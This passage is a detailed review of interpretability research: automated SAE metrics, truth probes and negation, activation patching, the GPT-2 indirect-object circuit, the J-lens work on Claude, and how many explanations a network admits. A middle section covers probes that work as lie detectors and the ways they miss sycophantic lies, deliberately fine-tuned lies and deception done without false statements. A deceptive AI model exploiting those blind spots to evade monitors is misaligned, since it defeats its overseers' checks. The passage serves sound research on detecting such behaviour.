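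Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomised versions of each. For the first version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. For the second, they did the same but kept the trained word vectors. The third was the model before its first training step. As a negative control, they also ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

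They scored the dictionaries by sampling 100 entries from each and having Llama 3.1 70B describe what activated each entry. The same model then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged, from the description alone, whether those tokens had activated the entry, which is easy if the description is good.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained network and its randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. Scores for identifying which passages contained an activating token were also similar for the trained and randomised networks, and the usual measures of how accurately the dictionary reconstructs the activations were broadly similar too. A researcher with only these numbers could not have told whether the network had learned anything.

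What did separate the networks was how many different tokens each entry responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this by entropy. If pᵢ is the share of an entry's activation that falls on token i, the entropy is

> H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. An entry that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not rise this way.

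In their examples, one entry from a fully randomised model responded to "Stark", whether in Starkville, Tony Stark or a lighting company called Stark Raving Solutions. Llama described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. An entry from an untrained model responded to "trainers", whether the word meant tennis coaches, running shoes or medical simulators. By contrast, an entry in the ninth layer of the trained model responded to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development bodies. The trained model also had simple entries, such as one in its first layer that responded to "Security".

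High entropy does not prove abstraction, since the noise control had the highest entropy and its entries made no sense. Only the trained model had entries that responded to many different tokens and had descriptions that predicted those responses well. Heap and colleagues conclude that a good average score does not show that sparse autoencoders have found something real in a trained model. They do not claim that the autoencoders find nothing real, and they tested only one family of models on one body of text.

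An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores of this kind separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for randomised networks in the smallest Pythia models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Anyone who tested the score on a one-layer network and then relied on it for a large one would therefore have been misled.

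The subject matter also makes a difference. Karvonen and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on chess-playing transformers and recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because many concepts correspond to rare words, so the text already has the sparse structure that the autoencoder is trained to find. A random network may pass that structure on. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork need not appear so directly in the input.

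### Truth probes and the word "not"

A probe that beats every null model may still detect the wrong property. If two properties always occur together in the training data, more of the same data can't show which one the probe detects. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in truth probes, partly because a reliable one could serve as a lie detector for language models.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained such probes on statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They always tested on a topic left out of training, which looks like a demanding test. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes for LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model, using small networks with several layers. At the model's last layer, a probe trained on the other topics correctly classified 82.6% of the statements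 about scientific facts.

Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the facts, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes' accuracy fell to 40.8%, worse than guessing. They trained new probes, adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but these probes reached only 52.6% accuracy on the negated facts. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training statements.

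Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for a statement without "not" and −1 for one with it. The product s × t is +1 if the statement would be true with any "not" removed, and −1 otherwise. A probe that tracks this product instead of t could do worse than chance on statements with "not".

| Statement | t | s | s × t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
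| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 |

On statements without "not", t and s × t are identical, so neither training on such statements nor testing on similar ones about a new topic can distinguish them. On negated statements they are exact opposites, so a probe that had learned s × t would get every one wrong.

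Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities in Llama 3.1 8B. The probes were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4, but up to layer 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. At layer 7, about 0.38 of the variation related to truth lay along a direction that flips with negation, and about 0.1 lay along one that does not. The shares were equal at layer 12, and after that the direction that does not flip had the larger share. The model seems to work out the effect of "not" gradually across layers, so a study of a single layer can capture an intermediate stage.

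This does not explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they probed the last layer and two others near the end. They used an older model, more varied statements and nonlinear probes, any of which could explain the difference.

### Harder statements and other kinds of lie

Negation is a small change, and probes that still work on negated statements may fail when statements change in other ways. Poulis and colleagues made the statements harder in steps. A probe trained on simple city facts transferred well to negations and to pairs of facts joined by "and". It did much worse on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Truth could still be decoded from the model on these statements, since a probe trained on them reached an AUROC of 0.82. But a probe trained on the two-city version, which the model can check without really counting,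 scored 0.57 on the five-city version, so truth was decodable along different directions in the two cases.

Arithmetic gave similar results. Probes that could detect whether "37 + 15 = 52" was correct got much worse with two operations and even worse with three. But at layer 25 the same probes, trained only on sums, transferred to the simple city facts with an average AUROC of 0.96. So changing the topic reduced performance less than adding steps did. Problems with more steps also make longer sentences, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out an effect of length. The largest model they tested had about 9 billion parameters.

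Work on a larger model suggests that a more general truth direction exists, but that probes trained on narrow data may not find it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports probes on Llama 3.3 70B that scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. Probes trained on any of five types of truth also worked on the other four, but they failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model goes along with the user, and on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth, which again means that it often had them backwards. A single probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them.

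That last result is encouraging for lie detection, but the probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie in the test. The result shows that a shared direction exists and leaves open whether the probe would catch a kind of lie missing from its training data. The paper also found that sycophantic lies had more in common with other kinds of lies in base models than in chat models. Further training had moved them apart, so a probe that works on a base model may need checking again on the chat model made from it.

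*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that training data can also confound the truth with the answer a model's instructions prescribe. If researchers fit a probe only on cases where the model complied with its instructions, the probe cannot distinguish the two. Testing on held-out data from the same set doesn't help, because the two coincide there as well. The remedy is to test on cases where they differ. The paper adds that a truth probe can fail even when a different linear probe could recover the truth from the same activations, so researchers should not take a failed probe as evidence that the model no longer represents the truth.

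Some probes do transfer. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a probe for deception, and *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced it on Llama 3.3 70B. The probe was trained on true statements under different instructions, but it reached an AUROC of 0.963 on a separate set of role-play scenarios. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary responses, it detected 86.7% of the deceptive ones. This is much better than the early truth probes did on negation, though it shows transfer to only one new setting.

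A probe that detected false statements perfectly could also miss a good deal of deception, because a model can mislead without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could do this reliably.

Probes should also be compared with a much simpler method, which is to ask the model. Anthropic researchers asked models to classify their own statements as truthful or not and got an average AUROC of 0.82, even though the test included lies that the models had been fine-tuned to tell. Their best method, which put the question to a model fine-tuned for honesty, raised the average to 0.88. These figures can't be compared directly with the probe scores above because the test sets differ. But if asking the model works about as well as reading its activations, the probe adds little to what researchers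 could learn from behaviour.

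## Do interventions on a network reveal its mechanism?

Researchers use interventions, like the feature swap in Haiku, to test whether a network uses the information that a probe can read. Inferring the steps of a computation from the effect of an intervention requires further assumptions, some of which turn out to be false.

### Activation patching step by step

In activation patching, researchers replace a component's activation with its value from another input and measure the change in output. For example, the natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". A convenient measure here is the logit difference, the network's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

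1. For the clean run, give the network this sentence and record its activations and the logit difference.
2. For the corrupted run, change the sentence so that the right answer changes, for instance by making Mary the giver. The logit difference should now be negative. Record everything again.
3. For the patched run, give the network one of the two sentences again, but overwrite one component's activation with its value from the other run. Let the later layers compute as usual from the altered state.
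4. Compare the patched logit difference with the other two.

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. If copying one attention head's clean activation into the corrupted run raises the difference to 1.5, it restores 4.5 of the 6 points lost, or 75%.

Patching can go in either direction. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests necessity, meaning whether the right answer depends on that component. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests sufficiency, meaning whether restoring that component alone brings the answer back. The two tests can disagree when components work together:

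| How two heads contribute | Corrupt one head in the clean run | Restore one head in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both | The answer breaks | The answer stays wrong |
| Either one is enough | The answer survives | The answer comes back |

A researcher who only corrupted single heads would miss both heads in the second row, and one who only restored single heads would miss both in the first. Calling a head "sufficient" also assumes that the rest of the network is in place. A head that copies a name to the output can restore the answer only if other components still work.

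### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known use of these methods. It examines how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, handles sentences like the one about Mary and John. The task is called indirect object identification because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. To the researchers' knowledge, the study was the largest attempt at the time to trace a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output.

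The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher probability in 99.3% of sentences. That figure compares only the two names, and the right name's probability averaged 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a benchmark, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the model.

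A head can affect the output directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, or indirectly, through later heads that use that addition as input. Wang and colleagues separated these routes with path patching, which replaces a head's activation only along chosen paths. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names, none repeated. Starting at the output, they found the heads with the largest direct effect, then the heads that influenced those, and so on backwards. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

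| Group | What its heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and record that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | Do the same job by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | At the end of the sentence, collect this information and steer the name movers away from "John" |
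| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers are missing |

They supported these descriptions with further tests. For example, to check that the three name movers copy names, they simulated each head attending fully to a name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

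To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues switched off every head outside the circuit. The logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full network's, so the circuit achieved 87% of the original performance. This test doesn't show whether the circuit works on other kinds of prompt or whether another circuit would do as well. The score also depends on the MLPs, which the explanation leaves out. The researchers kept them in place throughout the test, and when they removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

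The account did predict a new error. If the network finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong choices from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the share was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit, but the result is still some evidence for the account.

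### Testing the roles that an algorithm assigns

A high faithfulness score shows that a set of heads can produce the answer, but not that each head plays the role its label suggests. Interchange interventions, which Geiger and colleagues used in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), test this more directly. The researcher specifies an algorithm with named intermediate values and hypothesizes where the network holds each one. They then copy the activation at one of these locations from one run into another, make the same swap in the algorithm, and check whether the two outputs agree.

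Suppose someone claims that a certain location in a network holds the carry from the ones column. They run the network on 32 + 54, which has no carry, and overwrite that location with its activation from 47 + 28, which does. The result depends on what the location really holds:

| What the location holds | Answer to 32 + 54 after the swap |
|---|---|
| The carry alone | 96 |
| The last digit of the answer | 85 |
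| The total of the ones column | 95 |
| The whole answer | 75 |

All four results would show that the location matters, but only 96 supports the claim about the carry. One pair of sums could give 96 by chance, so researchers repeat the swap on many pairs and report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's.

Wang and colleagues used similar reasoning to test whether the duplicate token and induction heads pass on the repeated name itself or the position where it first appeared. When they patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with a different position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences that repeated a different name in the same position caused less than 8% of that fall. The heads therefore seem to pass on mainly a pointer to the earlier word, which was not obvious from their labels.

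Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests a whole explanation at once. The explanation must specify which differences between inputs matter to each component. The researcher then replaces each activation with one from another input, chosen at random from those that should serve equally well under the explanation. For 36 + 59, the location that supposedly holds the carry could take its activation from 17 + 25, which also carries a 1. A supposedly irrelevant component could take its activation from any sum. If the explanation is right, the network should still answer 95.

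This test is stricter than patching one location because it also tests the claim that everything else is irrelevant. But passing is informative only if the explanation is specific. If an explanation treats every detail of the input as relevant everywhere, replacements can only come from the same input, so it passes without explaining anything.

### Choosing a replacement value

Removing a component means putting something else in its place, and the choice can change the result. Suppose a head writes 11 when a sentence repeats a name and 9 when it doesn't, and a later component subtracts 10 and uses what remains. Now remove the head on a sentence that repeats a name:

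| Replacement | Value written | What the later component uses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | +1 |
| Zero | 0 | −10 |
| Mean over equal numbers of both kinds of sentence | 10 | 0 |
| Mean over sentences that all repeat a name | 11 | +1 |
| Value from a random sentence of either kind | 9 or 11 | −1 or +1 |

Replacing the head's output with zero makes the head look far more important than it is, because this also removes the constant 10 that the later component depends on. If the replacement is instead the head's mean output over sentences that all repeat a name, the head appears to do nothing, because that mean preserves the information being tested.

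Wang and colleagues ran into both problems. Replacing activations with zeros gave noisy results, so they switched to means. They took those means from sentences with three different names, because an average over their original sentences would have kept the information that a name repeats. They also averaged within each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. The choice of replacement method also changed the circuit's score in the addition network with 152 nodes. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which replacement method was used.

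A mean can also be a value that the network never produces. In the table above, the mean is 10, which the head never writes. The problem is worse for a network that represents the hours of a clock as points on a circle, because the mean of all the points is the centre, which represents no hour. Later layers never received that state in training, so we may learn little about how they normally work from their response to it.

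Patching in a real activation from another input avoids this for a single component, but patching several components can still produce a combination that no input would. One head might encode that John's name repeats while another encodes that Mary's does. Wang and colleagues deliberately created such conflicts in the S-inhibition heads, which carry both the repeated name and its position, by reversing one signal while keeping the other. Position had the greater effect. This is a sensible way to separate two signals that normally agree, though their relative strength may be different when they don't conflict.

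### Components that compensate

To check for heads they had missed, Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the circuit to fail. Other heads had begun to copy the name, and the researchers called the eight with the largest effect "backup name movers".

If one head normally adds 2 points to the logit difference, and a backup adds 1.5 points only when that head is missing, removing the head lowers the logit difference by only 0.5. Judging the head by that drop would underestimate its normal contribution by three quarters.

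Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in language models trained without dropout (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023), so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), found the effect across several model families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied between prompts. They traced part of it to the rescaling step just before the output. Removing a head can make the residual stream smaller, and the rescaling then enlarges everything that remains, so the score partly recovers without any other component taking over the missing head's function.

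Compensation also limits what faithfulness can show. A smaller version of the indirect-object circuit, without the backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full network's logit difference, so the circuit didn't need those heads to pass the faithfulness test. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full network and checked whether the two still performed alike. The circuit and network performed alike when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But a deliberate search found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between them, almost as large as the original logit difference of 3.56. The full circuit did about as badly on this search as the smaller one, so the network contains relevant structure that the seven groups don't capture.

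### Patching along a direction

Researchers often want to patch a single feature and leave the rest of a component's activation alone. If the feature is a direction v of length 1, they change only the part of the activation that lies along v:

> patched = base + ((source − base) · v) v

An intervention can produce an effect even if the network makes no use of the feature. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, (a, b), where a is +1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and b is always 0. The later layers ignore a and output b, so the concept has no influence on the output.

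Suppose we now patch along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from an input with the concept into one without it. The source is (1, 0) and the base is (−1, 0), so they differ by (2, 0). The part of that difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding it to the base gives (0, 1), which changes the output from 0 to 1.

Patching along a alone would have changed nothing because the later layers ignore a, and patching along b alone would have changed nothing because b is 0 in both inputs. Patching along the diagonal has an effect because a varies with the concept, and the patch turns that variation into a change in b, which does affect the output. This activates a pathway that is otherwise dormant.

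In this example, the output of 1 reveals the problem because no ordinary input produces it, but in a language model a dormant pathway could lead to an ordinary word such as "Mary". Makelov, Lange and Nanda, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), reported such cases in the indirect-object task and in factual recall. The risk is greatest when researchers search for whichever direction changes the output most, because such a search favors directions like the diagonal. Makelov and colleagues also showed a case in the indirect-object task where patching a direction worked as intended, at a location identified by the earlier circuit analysis.

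Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, defending interchange interventions on directions found by search. They argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the reported cases to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The two-dimensional example is valid even if Wu and colleagues are right, because it is arithmetic. Researchers still disagree about how to recognise a dormant pathway in a real network and how often a well-run search finds one. Until that is settled, researchers who find a direction that changes the output also need independent evidence that the network uses it on ordinary inputs.

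### A "global workspace" in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic have since used interventions to support a claim about how a whole model organises its processing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* takes the term "global workspace" from a theory of human consciousness. On that theory, many specialised processes run in the brain without our awareness, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that they can all read. Their claim about Claude is functional, and they take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

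They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. To build it, they measured how small changes in each layer's activations shift the final layer's activations at the same and later positions, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. This gives one direction per layer for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along a token's direction makes the model more likely to say that token, now or later. An activation's J-space component is the part that a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25, can reproduce.

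When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active in its middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it for the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps gave the expected new answer in 70% of 50 two-step questions, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the two seem to be separate steps. This suggests that the "spider" swap doesn't work merely because the "spider" direction contains some of the "8" direction.

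Their other tests address different parts of the claim:

| Intervention | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Change the item the model has thought of, using only part of its representation | The J-space part put the new item in the top five answers in 59% of trials, the rest in 5% | What the model reports depends on the J-space |
| Swap one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 types of question | 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, or 101 at double strength | Different computations can use the same direction |
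| Swap "Spanish" for "French" in questions about a Spanish passage | The model named the language as French but continued the passage in Spanish | Some processing bypasses the J-space |
| Remove the ten most active directions at each position | Two-step reasoning fell to near zero at the strongest setting, while sentiment classification barely changed | Some tasks need the J-space much more than others |
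| Switch off the 1% of heads that best relay J-space directions | Reports of an artificially inserted concept fell from 54% to 9%, with no such fall for random heads | Particular heads help to spread J-space content |

The design addresses some problems with simpler patching experiments. In two-step questions, swapping the J-space part of an intermediate concept changed the answer in 61% of trials, although that part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance in the concept's representation. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28%. The rest might have acted independently or caused later layers to rebuild the concept in the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant J-space values fixed, the 28% fell to 6%, which favours the second explanation.

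The J-lens is also less vulnerable to dormant pathways than a search for effective directions. In the two-dimensional example, it would pick out only b, because it measures only what the later layers respond to. A swap along b would then do nothing. Real networks are not linear, and the lens uses an average over prompts, so this result doesn't guarantee that every swap follows a pathway the model normally uses.

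At normal strength, 116 of the 192 swaps across question types did not give the expected answer. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly active, especially with number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or may represent them in a form that the directions for number words don't match. The second possibility reflects a general limit of the lens, which can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token.

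They don't claim that Claude has the full architecture described by the theory. They found no clearly separate specialised processors, and information spreads from layer to layer in a single pass instead of circulating in loops as it does in the brain. They also don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space, or whether the J-space is empty in the first third of the network or just unreadable by the lens there.

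Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond, including Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they call the finding a landmark but say that ignition, one of the theory's main signatures, has not yet been fully demonstrated. Ignition is the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of one piece of information into the workspace.

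Partly in response to questions from Dehaene and Naccache, Gurnee and colleagues added experiments. In one, they gave the model a blend of two country names. Early layers tracked the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, the activations settled near one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache also thought a capacity of about 25 active directions was high, because most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. However, many of the directions overlap in meaning. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at a time.

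Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, in the same collection, distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations are privileged, meaning the model can report them and reason with them flexibly. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream has the structure described by global workspace theory, in which a workspace connects specialised modules and broadcasts the same information to all of them. They find strong support for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. They don't object to the name "global workspace", but point out that the modules, and broadcasting in the theory's original sense, have not been shown.

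Butlin and colleagues are cautious about the second claim mainly because of how the J-lens finds its directions. It picks them for their influence on the model's output, so some of their wide influence inside the model is to be expected, even if each direction acts through its own mechanism. The heads that relay J-space content are the most direct evidence of a shared mechanism, but their scores are averages, and each head might relay only a fragment of the J-space. Butlin and colleagues would be more convinced by heads that relay more of it, and more faithfully.

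Anyone can look for such heads in a model with public weights. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has replicated some of the findings in one such model.

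## Is the explanation found the only one, and does it hold for other inputs?

Wang and colleagues' tests of the indirect-object circuit did not show whether it is the only explanation of the model's behavior or whether it works on other prompts. Researchers have since studied both questions in networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations, and in language models with more than a billion parameters.

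### What makes an explanation identifiable

In statistics, a model is identifiable if enough data would determine its parameters uniquely. Someone who can observe only the sum of two numbers can't identify the numbers, no matter how many observations they make. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes a given set of tests, so a stricter set might make an explanation identifiable when a looser one did not.

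Two explanations can differ without conflicting, for instance when one is more detailed than the other. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they address the same behaviour at the same level of detail but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

They tested the two main ways of looking for a mechanism. In a circuit-first search, researchers find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its components do. In an algorithm-first search, they propose an algorithm and then look for its variables in the activations, usually with interchange interventions.

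### Counting the explanations of an XOR network

The main example is a network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has only two hidden layers of three units each, so Méloux and colleagues could run every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network deleted. They found 85 that got every answer right.

They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value always matched the unit's activation. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 such interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

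One circuit can have several interpretations. For example, suppose two units in the first hidden layer have the activations below, and later layers output 1 whenever the two activations differ.

| Input A | Input B | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

To interpret the units as gates, a researcher has to choose the activation above which a unit counts as "on". With a cut-off of 2.5, unit 1 computes "A and not B", unit 2 computes "B and not A", and the network outputs 1 if either is on. With a cut-off of 0.5, unit 1 is off only when A is 0 and B is 1, unit 2 is off only when A is 1 and B is 0, and the network outputs 1 unless both are on. With a cut-off of 1.5, the units copy A and B, and the later layers do all the computation. All three accounts fit the activations on every input, but each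 describes the first layer's function differently.

Interchange interventions are a stricter test because they also check what happens when the network combines activations from different inputs. But they did not single out one explanation in the XOR network either. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas of limited depth that express XOR using AND, OR and NOT. They tested only two candidate algorithms on this network, and both passed, with 159 ways to locate them in the activations that all had perfect scores. The test therefore did not determine which algorithm the network uses or where it is located.

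These counts may overstate the disagreement, because adding an idle connection to a perfect circuit can produce another perfect circuit that nobody would consider a new explanation of the network. In these experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

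No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are lower bounds because the researchers skipped the denser circuits to keep the search manageable.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A language model performs many tasks with the same weights, so its mechanisms might be more constrained than those of a network that learns only XOR. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. However, those layers had only three units each, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

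### Matching any algorithm to any network

An algorithm-first search needs an alignment map, which specifies the part of the network's activations that stands for each variable in the algorithm. The simplest map assigns each variable its own neurons. A linear map can also assign a variable a direction spread across many neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory behind such searches and proposes that theory as a common language for the field. It also warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

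Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function φ. An intervention then translates two activations with φ, swaps the entries that stand for one variable, and translates back:

> new activation = φ⁻¹(φ(base), with the variable's entries taken from φ(source))

They proved that any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

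- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. Suppose someone wants to show that a network stores the carry in 36 + 59 as a separate variable. Every sum produces a different activation, so a complex enough map can identify the sum from its activation and look up whether it has a carry. After the swap, the map can produce an activation that makes the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires. The match would be perfect even if the network never computed a carry, because the map would compute it instead, as a large probe can.

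Sutter and colleagues argue that the second assumption holds almost surely for untrained transformers if rounding is ignored, and that the third seems to hold in practice, although both can fail. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

In their experiments, however, such maps were often easy to learn. They trained maps of increasing complexity on the indirect-object task, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm checks which of the two names is repeated and outputs the other. Complex non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to randomly weighted models of every size, even though those models can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map gave near-perfect results throughout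 training.

Linear maps gave more sensible results, with scores that roughly tracked the model's own performance and came close to perfect only when training was complete. The general proof doesn't apply if the map must be linear, but this restriction assumes that the network represents the relevant variables linearly, and there is good evidence that some networks represent some things in other ways. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

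Testing the map on new data also makes a high score somewhat stronger evidence. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map's score dropped sharply, which suggests that the map had memorised facts about particular names. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, and probing researchers never settled the same question about probes. Until someone settles it, a perfect interchange score is convincing only if the researcher reports how flexible the map was and tests it on held-out inputs of a different kind.

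### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

The XOR study shows that a tiny network can have many incompatible explanations. In a language model, two circuits that look different may still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a simple copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word and ten distractors. It then reads the first five words again and has to produce the target.

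The task is the same whether the words are common or rare. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data, and made a fifth, control set by sampling across the bands. They used only lowercase words and matched word lengths across the bands. They then searched for circuits with an automated method called ACDC, which removes connections that barely affect the output. Running it three times on each set of words in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) gave 75 circuits.

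At first, the circuits appeared to specialise by word frequency. In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band shared slightly more connections than circuits from different bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also somewhat larger. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. These results alone could reasonably have led a researcher to report separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

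To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that all five conditions shared and added the connections unique to one condition. If those extra connections were specialised, they should mainly help with their own words. They measured this as

> transfer = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions ÷ gain on the original condition

| Pythia model | Circuit's connections shared by all five conditions | Gain on original condition (points) | Gain on other conditions (points) | Transfer |
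|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 73.7% | 12.2 | 9.9 | 81% |
| 160M | 50.7% | 30.4 | 28.2 | 93% |
| 410M | 36.4% | 45.0 | 43.4 | 96% |
| 1B | 38.9% | 51.3 | 48.5 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 27.2% | 75.6 | 73.3 | 97% |

The supposedly specialised connections helped almost as much with other words as with their own. Only 1–2% of them appeared in all three repeats. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by at most 3 points.

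The connections common to all five conditions did not match the full circuit's accuracy on their own, and in the largest model they recovered only 13.7% of it. But in every model above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between this small core and the full circuit. The core included most of the attention heads that previous work suggests would be involved in a copying task.

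Redundancy can explain why the circuits differ. If either of two connections is enough, a search that removes one has to keep the other, and small differences in the input can decide which one it removes. Two searches can therefore find different circuits in the same network, which has both connections and may use them for the same purpose.

Equal accuracy doesn't prove that two circuits work the same way, so the researchers also swapped activations between prompts from different bands. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time, and swaps across bands worked about as well as swaps within a band. The swaps were most effective fairly late in the network, at layer 23 of 24 in the 410-million-parameter model. The answer may be nearly complete by then, so these results provide weaker evidence about the steps that led to it.

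### Scoring components or connections

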